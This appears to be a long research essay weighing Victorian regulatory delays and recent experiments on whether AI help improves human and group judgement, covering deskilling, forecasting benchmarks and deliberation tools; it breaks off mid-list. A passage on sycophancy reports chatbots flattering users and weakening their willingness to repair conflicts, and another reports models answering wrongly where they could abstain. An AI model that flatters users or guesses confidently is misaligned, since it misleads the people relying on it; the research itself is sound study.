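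The private bodies lobbied against compulsory inspection, and a parliamentary committee, whose chairman also sat on the committee of Fairbairn's association, rejected it in 1871. The law passed in 1882 required explosions to be reported to the Board of Trade, the department for commerce, which could order an inquiry, but it did not make inspection compulsory. By then deaths had been falling for about a decade. Bartrip can't say exactly why, but suggests that possible causes include stronger steel, better riveting, private inspection and improved medical care.

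### The length and cost of the delays

| Problem | Harm on record | Officials or Parliament recognise it | Remedy with a visible effect | Harm to remedy | Recognition to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child labour in mills | 1784 | 1802, first Act | 1833, paid inspectors | 49 years | 31 years |
| Cholera in London | 1832 | 1842, Chadwick's report | 1865, main sewers | 33 years | 23 years |
| Boiler explosions | Before 1810 | 1817, committee on steamboats | About 1870, deaths begin to fall | At least 60 years | About 53 years |

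The dates are debatable. For example, counting compulsory schooling as the working remedy for child labour would add 43 years to that delay. Most of each delay came after officials knew about the problem, and that should hold even with the later date. A tool that revealed every hazard on its first day would have shortened the wait by 18 years for the mill children and 10 years for Londoners, but both groups would still have waited more than two decades.

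In the later years, officials lacked a different kind of information: how cholera spread, how old mill children were and which boilers were corroded. Even so, Snow's evidence about cholera failed to persuade the officials who needed it, and Fairbairn's association could not make anyone act on much of what it knew about boilers.

Britain did eventually deal with all three problems, but the delays harmed many of the people who lived through them. A child who entered a mill at seven in 1802 was protected on paper, but was 38 when the first paid inspectors started work. Cholera killed about 25,000 Londoners between Chadwick's report and the opening of the sewers. Boiler explosions killed some 1,100 people between 1860 and the spring of 1877, by which time the remedy that engineers recommended was more than 20 years old. A boiler-maker told the parliamentary committee that "nobody seems to suffer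 very much except those who are hurt by the explosion".

Faster action would have helped with boiler explosions and child labor, where people understood the harm, but it might have made cholera worse, because people did not yet understand its cause. If London had carried out Chadwick's ideas at once in 1842, it would have flushed its cesspools into its drinking water six years sooner.

By perhaps the 1870s, Britain was solving such problems faster than new ones arose. But it failed to prevent the harm in all three cases, because every protection came after people had died. Britain could survive these delays because no boiler explosion or epidemic could have destroyed the country.

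### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of the English working class. The economic historian Robert Allen later named a period of slow wage growth after him. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) estimates that output per worker grew 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) grew 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900 real wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123 per cent against 90 per cent.

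Allen's explanation rests on a shortage of capital and doesn't require anyone to have acted badly. New machines made it profitable to equip workers with more capital, but Britain had too little to equip them all, so the owners of capital could earn a higher return. The rate of profit roughly doubled, from about 10 per cent to more than 20. In his model, people save out of profits and rents but hardly at all out of wages, so higher profits paid for more factories and machines. Around the middle of the nineteenth century, the stock of capital caught up with what the technology required, and after that wages rose along with output.

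Other economic historians dispute both the size of the pause and its cause.

| Estimate for 1780 to 1840 | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | 46% | 12% |
| Crafts, reworking Allen's method | 39% | 18% |
| Clark | | 46.5% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | | 35% |

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, who reports the other figures, makes the most telling objection to Allen's account. He points out that economists have to use two different prices to answer two different questions. Suppose a weaver earns 10 shillings a week, and cloth falls from 12 pence a yard to 8 while bread costs the same as before. The weaver can buy no more bread. But the employer, who used to pay that wage by selling 10 yards, must now sell 15. If the weaver also makes half as much cloth again, labour's share of the product hasn't changed at all.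 In symbols,

labour's share = (w / p) ÷ (Y / L)

where w is the money wage, p the price of what workers produce, and Y / L output per worker. Allen had to use the cost of living for p. With the better price series that has since appeared, Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860, where Allen had it falling to 44.4. Profits did take a larger share, at the expense of landowners.

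Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, in *Unreal wages*, object that most wage series multiply a day's pay by a guess at the number of days worked, and instead use payments to people hired by the year. Allen and Crafts are unconvinced by Clark's much more optimistic series, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer Humphries and Weisdorf's either. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin*, accept that wages stagnated but attribute this to rapid population growth. Crafts thinks the same population growth would have cut wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries, so even a small rise was a respectable result.

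In *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, the technology think tank ITIF uses the higher estimates to argue that people who fear a repeat with AI have misread history. It has a point in disputing the claim that workers waited 50 years for any gain. But even Clark's estimate of 46.5 per cent over 60 years is less than 0.7 per cent a year, and someone who started work at 10 in 1780 would have been 70 by the end of that period.

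The dispute over what caused Engels' pause matters more here than the dispute over its size. If wages stayed low because capital was scarce or too many workers were competing for jobs, then slow institutions did not cause the pause, and a better-informed Parliament could not have ended it quickly. The Corn Laws, tariffs that kept bread expensive until 1846, are the obvious exception, though Allen suspects they were incidental. The pause is good evidence that technology can raise output long before most people feel much benefit, but weaker evidence about how fast institutions learn.

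### Remedies that industry produced

Some historians think that industrial society produced many of the remedies for its own problems. *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government* (MacDonagh, 1958) describes the process as almost automatic. Somebody exposes an evil that the public finds intolerable, and Parliament passes a law that nobody enforces. The evil continues, so Parliament appoints officers, who find loopholes and report them. Their reports lead to a stricter law, and in time the officers gain the discretion to deal with problems as they appear. MacDonagh based this account on the laws on emigrant ships, and it fits the mill laws fairly well. The 1802 Act had no inspectors, the 1833 Act had four, and the 1844 Act added rules for fencing off machinery.

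MacDonagh also saw that this changed the character of law, because inspectors were supposed to act before an offence was committed. He quotes the lawyer John Willis's remark that the common law, like the nineteenth-century God, "waits for you to commit the sin and then pounces".

Boilers do not fit his theory well. By the 1850s they were killing more people than the whole textile industry that the Factory Acts covered, but the government appointed no inspectors. Saying that the public found those deaths tolerable would make the theory impossible to disprove, as the historian Jenifer Hart complained, because whatever people tolerated would be tolerable by definition. More likely, the cycle needs somebody inside government to start it. Throughout the 1860s, the Home Office and the Board of Trade each insisted that boilers were the other's responsibility, so no official had the job of counting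 the deaths and asking for more powers.

*The Control Revolution* (Beniger 1986) credits businesses with solving a problem that steam power created. Steam moved goods through the American economy faster than people could keep track of them. Trains collided, and railways lost freight cars for months at a time. Companies responded to this crisis of control with timetables, chains of command, standard forms, filing systems and the telegraph. In the statistician Cosma Shalizi's summary of the book, the information society began with the railways in the 1830s and took off after 1880. The companies' methods worked partly by leaving out information. Beniger defined rationalisation as "the destruction or ignoring of information in order to facilitate its processing" (quoted in the reading notes *Beniger 1986*). This is close to what Farrell and Shalizi, who see AI as part of one long industrial revolution,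 call coarse-graining.

Beniger's account is the best historical support for the hopeful view of AI tools, since faster machines created both the problem and the demand for its solution. But a railway company that lost a freight car paid for the loss and could order its own staff to find it, whereas nobody in a cotton mill lost money because a nine-year-old was exhausted. Boilers were an intermediate case. An explosion could ruin the owner as well as kill the workers, yet four owners in five still did without independent inspection.

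The third remedy was a better civil service. In 1854 Sir Stafford Northcote and Sir Charles Trevelyan recommended that the government choose officials by open competitive examination instead of patronage. Most of the Whig ministers in the cabinet opposed this. An order of 1855 made competition optional and left appointments with the heads of departments, which MacDonagh calls a backward step. Open competition became the norm only in 1870. According to Gowan's *The Origins of the Administrative Elite*, MacDonagh thought the first purpose of the report was to loosen the aristocracy's hold on government. This may explain the 16-year delay, since the people who had to approve the reform were the ones who handed out the jobs. Open competition came too late to explain the first Factory Acts or the Public Health Act.

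### Votes and unions

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson deny that industry spreads its benefits by itself. They argue that early factory owners chose machines that replaced skilled workers, and that the owners closely supervised those who remained. Ordinary people gained, in their account, only once later technologies such as the railways had created new kinds of work and workers had won the power to demand a share through unions and the vote. Unlike Allen, who sees capital catching up with technology, they see a political struggle that workers might have lost.

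The dates give some support to the view that wider voting rights led to reform. Parliament extended the vote to many working men in the towns in 1867 and in the countryside in 1884, and gave unions secure legal standing in 1871. The Public Health Act of 1875 finally obliged towns to act on sanitation, and schooling became compulsory in 1876. But the country was also becoming richer and doctors were learning more, so the order of events does not prove that votes caused the reforms. Some reforms also came earlier. When Parliament passed the Factory Act of 1833, very few factory workers could vote, and the pressure came from campaigners for a ten-hour day, the anti-slavery movement and even some mill-owners.

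Organised workers got only part of what they wanted from the boiler law. From 1875 the Trades Union Congress asked for official certificates for boiler attendants. Employers resisted, allegedly because certified men would cost more, and the 1882 Act left certificates out. The unions backed it anyway because a law they had won in 1880 made employers liable for some injuries to their workers. If an inquiry established who had neglected a boiler, an injured stoker could now use its report against his employer. Before 1880 the same report would have been of little use to him. Acemoglu and Johnson's case therefore seems strongest where information already existed but nobody was obliged to act on it, as was usual for much of the century.

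### How well the comparison fits AI

Institutions in industrial Britain fell behind technology even though technology advanced slowly. Crafts estimates that output per worker grew by a little under 0.4 per cent a year in the 60 years after 1770. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, governments would have to deal with a problem like child labour in five years instead of 49 just to match the Victorians. That is a strong reason not to take comfort from the nineteenth century. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread at the pace of human organisations, the nineteenth century is a much better guide, though a delay of several decades would still be a poor result.

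The Victorians did sometimes move fast. Parliament passed the sewer law in 18 days once its members had to smell the sewage themselves. Before then, they had lacked a reason to hurry. A technology that causes sudden and visible harm to powerful people might create similar urgency.

Governments also know far more now. In 1802 Parliament had no inspectorate, no register of births and hardly any experience of regulating industry, while a modern government can choose among inspection, licensing, compulsory insurance and liability laws that other countries have already tried. British factory law, as Innes notes, became a model abroad. Having a model makes a law quicker to design, but perhaps does little else to speed reform. The American states in Ogburn's study of cultural lag could have copied Germany's accident compensation from 1884, but most of the industrial ones took about 30 years to do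 so.

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a handful of inspectors could in principle visit all of them, whereas boiler inspectors would have needed to reach at least 100,000 boilers under pavements, hotels and mills. But a concentrated industry is also better placed to influence its regulators. Fairbairn's association was sincere about safety, and its members' boilers had a good record. Bartrip nevertheless concludes that by setting up its own inspectors, the association almost certainly delayed official ones, who might have reached the owners it could not persuade. AI companies that test their own models may also delay official inspection, even if their tests are honest.

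The largest difference is that AI can do the clerical work itself. Telegraphs carried messages and filing cabinets stored them, but clerks still had to write, read and compare them. In a few weeks, four inspectors with a language model could have checked the attendance book of every mill in the country against the register of births. With the same help, Snow might have compared the two water companies in days.

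That would probably have saved the most time in the case of the mill children, because the evidence against their employers was largely on paper. Even there, the inspectors' assistants had no right to enter a mill at will until 1844, and a model can only check the books that an owner chooses to keep. It would have saved less time with cholera, since the committee that rejected Snow's explanation already had his figures. It would have helped least with boilers, because nobody recorded that there was a brick on the safety valve.

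## Whether individuals judge better with AI help

A Victorian inspector with a language model could have read far more attendance books without judging any better what to do about them. Experiments can settle part of the question of whether AI help improves judgment, as long as we distinguish three things they measure: how well people answer while using a tool, how well they judge when to trust it, and how well they judge after losing access to it. People can answer well by simply copying the tool, so knowing when to trust it and judging soundly without it are much closer to wisdom.

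### Better answers while the tool is present

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments, most of them on kinds of AI older than language models. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By this measure, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

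Language models might have changed this, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the authors checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The new study covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70 per cent of people without it. Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations. This loss is larger than in the earlier analysis, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

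The planning officer imagined earlier, who judges 60 cases in 100 soundly alone and has a tool that is sound in 80, can help to explain the pattern. Suppose both are right in 50 cases, only the tool is right in 30, only the officer is right in 10, and both are wrong in the last 10. Let r be the share of the tool's 30 good corrections that the officer accepts, and q the share of its 10 bad corrections that the officer resists. With the tool, the officer gets

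50 + 30r + 10q

cases right. Perfect discernment would give 90, better than either could manage alone. But an officer who accepts 70 per cent of the good corrections and resists 40 per cent of the bad ones scores 75, which is better than 60 and worse than 80.

A better tool makes it harder for the officer to add anything. If the tool is right in 95 cases out of 100, and the officer alone is right in only 2 of the other 5, an officer who rejects even one good correction in ten will do worse than the tool, however many of its mistakes the officer catches. A strong tool therefore improves its users' judgement a lot but still leaves them less accurate than the tool alone, which fits what the two analyses found. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when the person was stronger, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In the 2026 analysis, people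 improved most over their unaided work when the AI was stronger.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, and when the AI explained its answers. These are only associations, since the experiments differed in many other ways. The pooled figure also mixes speed, accuracy and creative quality. Many of the models were probably old by the time Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results, because the studies had to pass peer review first. The analysis does not cover learning.

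### A system's skill and its user's skill

In a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026, an AI system diagnosed cases much more accurately than doctors did. Researchers turned 304 difficult published cases and 325 emergency admissions into step-by-step exercises, in which the system or a doctor started with the patient's complaint, asked questions, ordered tests and named a disease. The system was right in 83.2 per cent of the difficult cases and generalist doctors in 36.1 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. In the emergency cases the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 per cent. Doctors without reference materials were right in only 22 per cent of the difficult cases, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026).

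The doctors worked alone, whereas a hospital would usually send such cases to specialists or a team. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that most of the skill came from the underlying language model. GPT-5 with a short prompt diagnosed 78.9 per cent of the cases correctly, using an estimated 8,400 dollars of tests per case. Microsoft's software, which makes several AI agents discuss the diagnosis, added about four percentage points and saved about 3,000 dollars. It helped a weaker model much more, raising its accuracy from 46.4 to nearly 69 per cent.

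The comparison set the system against doctors but did not test doctors who use it, so it cannot show whether the system improves their judgement. Suppose that, of 100 difficult cases, both would get 33 right, only the system would get another 50 right, and only the doctor another 3. A doctor who accepted half of the system's good corrections and rejected all its bad ones would be right in 61 cases, up from 36 without help. Patients would benefit greatly, but we would learn little about the doctor's judgement, because nearly all of the gain would come from deferring to the system. Microsoft plans a hospital test in Boston in which patients will use the system alongside their normal treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The test should show whether the system is still skilled outside a simulation, but it will again compare the system with doctors.

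### Knowing when to trust the tool

The best evidence on how people choose among an AI's suggestions comes from a trial with small businesses in Kenya, which the researchers describe in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. They recruited 640 owners of shops, farms, car washes and similar firms, and from May to November 2023 gave half of them a business adviser on WhatsApp, built on GPT-4. Four in five owners had never used generative AI.

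*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the journal version of the study, could not rule out that the AI adviser made no difference on average. But in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues found opposite effects for strong and weak businesses. Owners whose businesses were already doing well did just over 15 per cent better with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse.

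The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they picked and how they carried them out. This is probably the clearest evidence in any of these experiments that a tool's value depends on the user's existing judgement, and it supports Borretti's expectation that capable people will gain most. But judgement may not explain the whole gap. Carrying out a good suggestion often takes money or staff, and a struggling owner may have chosen cheap suggestions because the business could afford nothing else. Practice with the tool might also have narrowed the gap over a longer trial.

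Users would find it easier to choose well if the tool's guesses looked different from its knowledge. The testing firm behind Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

so the rate ignores every question that the model gets right. Around the end of October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4 per cent, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11 per cent. The third lowest, Command A+, had 14 per cent.

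The model that gives the most right answers is not necessarily the safest to believe. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of right answers, 68 per cent. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22 questions in 100 wrongly and left only about 10 unanswered or half answered. By the formula above, that is a rate of roughly 70 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon, by the same arithmetic, got about 59 right and 5 wrong, and left 36 unanswered or half answered. A user who believed every full answer would be misled about one time in four by Fable 5.1 and one time in thirteen by Carbon. Errors should be rarer on ordinary questions, since these are deliberately hard. Even so, Carbon would be the better choice for an official who checks nothing, though one who checks everything would probably prefer Fable 5.1 because it gives more right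 answers.

### After the tool has gone

Three sets of results concern deskilling, the loss of a person's own ability through reliance on a tool. The best known comes from a high school mathematics course in Turkey, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). About 1,000 pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, with a version that had safeguards designed to guide them without giving away answers, or without AI. They then all took an exam alone. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. The safeguards removed almost all of that harm.

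Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that 10 to 15 minutes of AI help is enough to worsen people's performance once the help is removed. They ran three experiments on 1,222 adults, two with fractions and one with reading. In the first, some participants worked on 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had been given the AI solved 57 per cent of these, against 74 per cent for the others.

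The researchers noticed that their own screening had exaggerated that gap. They had dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who couldn't do fractions. People with the AI could pass this check by copying, so 97 per cent of them stayed in the sample, compared with 74 per cent of the people without it. The second experiment tested everyone on easy fractions before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent. People with the AI also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could have been due to chance.

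Most of the harm fell on people who used the AI in one particular way.

| Group in the second experiment | Share of those given AI | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI offered | | 77% | 7% |
| Asked the AI mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Had the AI but did not use it | 12% | 89% | 7% |

The groups had done about equally well on the easy test beforehand, which suggests that how they used the tool mattered. But participants chose how to use it, and those who didn't take answers from it may have cared more about fractions. Pay did not depend on right answers, so nobody lost money by copying. The final problems came straight after the session, so they can't show whether the gap lasts. Liu and colleagues think AI takes away the practice through which people become competent, but they warn against concluding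 that it weakens ability at every task. In an interview with FutureEd about another study of mathematics students, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Rismanchian feared that "this cognitive surrender might be going on in writing, science, everything".

Professionals who use AI may lose skills they already have. *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, by Reiss, describes four Polish centres that began using AI routinely in colonoscopies in late 2021. The software marks suspicious growths on the screen and is not a language model. Researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software at these centres before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. HMP Global Learning Network gives a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points for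 the fall, which persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and attributed it partly to over-reliance on AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that something else may have changed at the same time, because researchers did not assign doctors at random to years with and without AI. Another research team's colonoscopy study suggests the opposite, and a commentary on it is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Deskilling among experts is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that copying stops novices from learning.

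Somebody might reply that lost skill does not matter if the tool stays, just as few people miss the memory that writing cost them. The reply can be put in figures. Suppose AI finds adenomas in x more patients per hundred in the share t of colonoscopies where doctors use it, and that doctors find them in 6 fewer per hundred in the rest. Patients gain overall if

t × x > 6 × (1 − t)

If AI is used in half of all procedures, x must exceed 6, but 0.7 is enough if it is used in nine out of ten. So a fair amount of deskilling is acceptable for a task that the software does well nearly everywhere.

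The reply works less well for judgement. A planning officer needs judgement most when the tool is running but its advice does not suit the case, and making the tool more widely available does not help in those cases.

### Tools built to make people think

Optimists can fairly object that ordinary chatbots, which give a complete answer to almost any question, are the wrong tools to test. They propose tools that improve people's thinking instead. Researchers have begun to test a simple version called a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance of the AI's answer, for instance by delaying the answer or making the user ask for it.

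*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested one such step in a data science course at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 then produced eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had designed four of these to be bad. One cited an invented theory with invented references, one recommended irrelevant data, one drew a false conclusion from possible results, and one put the main hypothesis in the wrong place. Some students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to write down why.

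Students who had to give reasons accepted 41 per cent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 per cent among students who did not. The requirement did not make them suspicious of everything, since they accepted 86 per cent of the sound suggestions, against 81 per cent without it. They became better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, the ability that participants in the Kenyan trial lacked, and a 24-point drop is large for such a simple measure.

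In the planning example, an officer who accepts 81 per cent of good corrections and 65 per cent of bad ones gets about 78 cases right, slightly fewer than the tool alone. If the officer accepts only 41 per cent of bad ones, they get about 80 right, the same as the tool. A step that makes people think can therefore prevent many of the errors caused by careless acceptance and still leave people using the tool no more accurate than the tool alone.

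Many of the written reasons were also superficial, and they showed that students often lacked the knowledge to recognise a flaw. A student who has never heard of a theory can't easily tell that it does not exist. Four of the eight suggestions were bad, a much higher share than a good tool would normally produce, and someone who expects few errors may write "looks fine" more readily. The 129 students took part in a single activity, so nobody knows whether they became more careful in later work or only while they had a box to fill in.

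Another approach is to have people decide before they see any help. *Thinking Twice* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants solve brain teasers such as the Monty Hall problem. One group can choose an answer alone, then use a few ready-made ChatGPT prompts and choose again. The solo attempt is optional because the designers think a nudge should be easy to avoid. This respects users' freedom to choose, but it lets the people least inclined to think skip the step intended for them. A government department could more easily make the solo attempt compulsory for its officials than a company could for its customers.

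Tutors that ask questions are a third design. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) mentions Iris, a programming tutor that replies with hints and counter-questions, and notes that such systems can increase engagement but often lack a way to turn it into extra learning. The safeguards in the Turkish trial fit this description. When working alone, pupils who had used the careful tutor did about as well as pupils who had never had AI, so the design prevented a loss but didn't make them noticeably more able.

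These are small, early tests of modest tools, and better designs may do more. So far they support only the claim that a tool can make people more selective while they use it and can avoid making their judgment worse. To support the optimists' larger hope, a trial would have to show that people who used a tool for months then judged better without it than people who never had it.

### Flattery and choices about values

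A chatbot that agrees with its user can damage judgement without saying anything false. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on conflicts between people. In one, participants read a hypothetical chat in which the AI either flattered the user or did not. In another, they talked to the AI live. Flattery made participants more convinced that they were in the right and reduced their willingness to repair the conflict by 28 per cent after the hypothetical chat and 10 per cent after the live one.

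The flattering replies mentioned the other person less often and seldom prompted the user to consider that person's point of view. This may be why people became less willing to apologise, though the researchers looked for an explanation only after they had the main result. They think anyone may be susceptible, not only people who are vulnerable or new to the technology.

The study measured what participants said they would do, and an angry person may still apologise the next morning. It also compared the flattering chatbot only with one that did not flatter, so we don't know whether a flattered user ends up worse than someone who consulted nobody or a loyal friend. But if one chatbot makes people less willing to make peace than another does, its designers have some influence over how people treat each other. A company that rewards its model for pleasing users would tend to push that influence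 in the wrong direction.

These experiments come closest to testing wisdom in the full sense when they study conflicts between people. Fractions, brain teasers and diagnoses have right answers, and a Kenyan shopkeeper with an open-ended problem can still count the money at the end of the week. Researchers can therefore tell which advice was good and measure whether people accepted it. When someone has to weigh caring for a parent against a career, researchers have no right answer to check against, and r and q from the planning example have no agreed values.

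Some findings should carry over to hard choices, most of which rest partly on facts. People who accept an invented reference in a research proposal will probably accept an invented fact about care homes. Pausing to give a reason may also help, since it doesn't depend on there being a right answer. The improvement in scores does not carry over, because it came mostly from a tool that could supply the right answer.

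*Why This and Not That?* (2026) recruited 62 people in the middle of a major life decision. They wrote down their thoughts alone until they had nothing to add, then continued with a conversational agent. This is a sensible way to find considerations a person has missed. But everyone went through the same two stages, so any new thought might have come from the agent or just from spending longer on the question.

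A stronger trial would give one group the agent and another the same extra time with a blank page, then follow up with both a year later. Researchers would ask participants which facts they wish they had considered, and check whether those facts were already in their notes. This would be more useful than asking whether they regret the choice, since people tend to justify what they can no longer undo.

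## Whether groups foresee and agree better with AI help

Groups such as ministries, parliaments and neighbourhoods make most important decisions about technology. They have to form a shared view of what is coming and then agree on what to do. Foresight is fairly easy to test, because forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened. Agreement is harder to test, because a group can endorse a statement and then do nothing.

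### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives a river a 70 per cent chance of flooding this winter, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it floods and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

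If the true probability of a flood is q and the forecaster says p, the score will on average be

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Nobody can reduce the first term on the right, which reflects luck. The second term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by saying what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 70 per cent but says 95 to get attention should expect a score 0.0625 worse than if they had said 70.

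Forecasters' scores on different questions are not directly comparable, because a forecaster who answers easier questions will look better. Much of the dispute about AI forecasters stems from this problem.

### AI systems against expert forecasters

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI predictions of future events with those of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Some questions come automatically from databases of share prices or armed conflicts, and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. According to Epoch AI, which republishes the scores, they account for question difficulty and run from 0 to 100 per cent, with 50 for an uninformed guess.

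In ForecastBench's first results, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, Cassi AI's, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, discards what is irrelevant and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final number. Cassi AI's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions.

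Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone, although they normally do better in teams, and they answered different questions from the ones AI systems get now. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its statistical method for linking the two sets of questions becomes less reliable over time. The human record also includes only 57 resolved market questions, which count for as much as 521 database questions. Some AI forecasts may be little more than copies of market prices. Those of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if people test new systems every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance.

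Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the problem of old scores by giving professionals and AI bots the same questions at the same time. Its spring 2026 contest had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus. In the summer contest, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That is far too little to rule out chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring. Four of them still beat every individual bot in the summer contest. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). The best AI systems have caught up with expert forecasters on questions that resolve within months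 and have clear answers.

Good Judgment's best counterexample concerns American interest rates. In a test by the Financial Times, an AI system did no better than the market, and its output stated that it had relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters were 100 per cent sure of a rate cut in September 2025, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s, and the cut came. If the market's probability was 92 per cent, its Brier score was 0.0064, close to the superforecasters' perfect 0. Without a cut, the superforecasters would have scored 1, the worst possible, and the market 0.85. One meeting can't show whether the superforecasters had better judgement or were overconfident and lucky.

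### From a forecast to a decision

A better forecast is useful only if it changes a decision. Suppose a water authority can spend 2 million on its reservoir to avoid losing 10 million in a drought. The work is worth doing if the chance of drought is above 20 per cent, so a forecast that moves the estimate from 15 to 25 per cent should change the plan. A forecast that moves it from 40 to 45 per cent makes no difference.

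Officials also tend to need a harder type of forecast, one that predicts what will happen if they adopt a policy. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told the blog that the systems had improved but were probably still behind the best superforecasters. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Voters may throw out a government because the economy is already failing, so a bad economy will tend to follow the opposition's victory even if the opposition didn't cause it. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI on a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

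Forecasters are also unusually bad at predicting AI itself. In summer 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did. A single miss proves little, but according to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters have underestimated AI every year. For anyone who hopes forecasts will help governments prepare for AI, this is a bigger concern than the ranking on ForecastBench.

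Some people do act on AI forecasts. Hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers, one company's co-founder says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Mantic, a British start-up, supplies a large American company with scenarios for future regulation and has worked for the British government. Neither this article nor Astral Codex Ten, which says it is hard to make politicians take forecasts seriously, names a public decision that changed because of an AI forecast. A trader can act on a small advantage in an afternoon, but a minister has to persuade colleagues and must explain the decision to voters if the unlikely outcome happens.

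### Finding words that a group can endorse

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to help people who disagree. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German theorist who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on British adults, usually in groups of five. Discussing one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, takes about 15 minutes.

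1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and reasons.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and picks the winners.
5. The group ranks the leading drafts for real, and each person criticises the winner in private.
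6. The system drafts new statements in light of the criticisms, and the group votes again.

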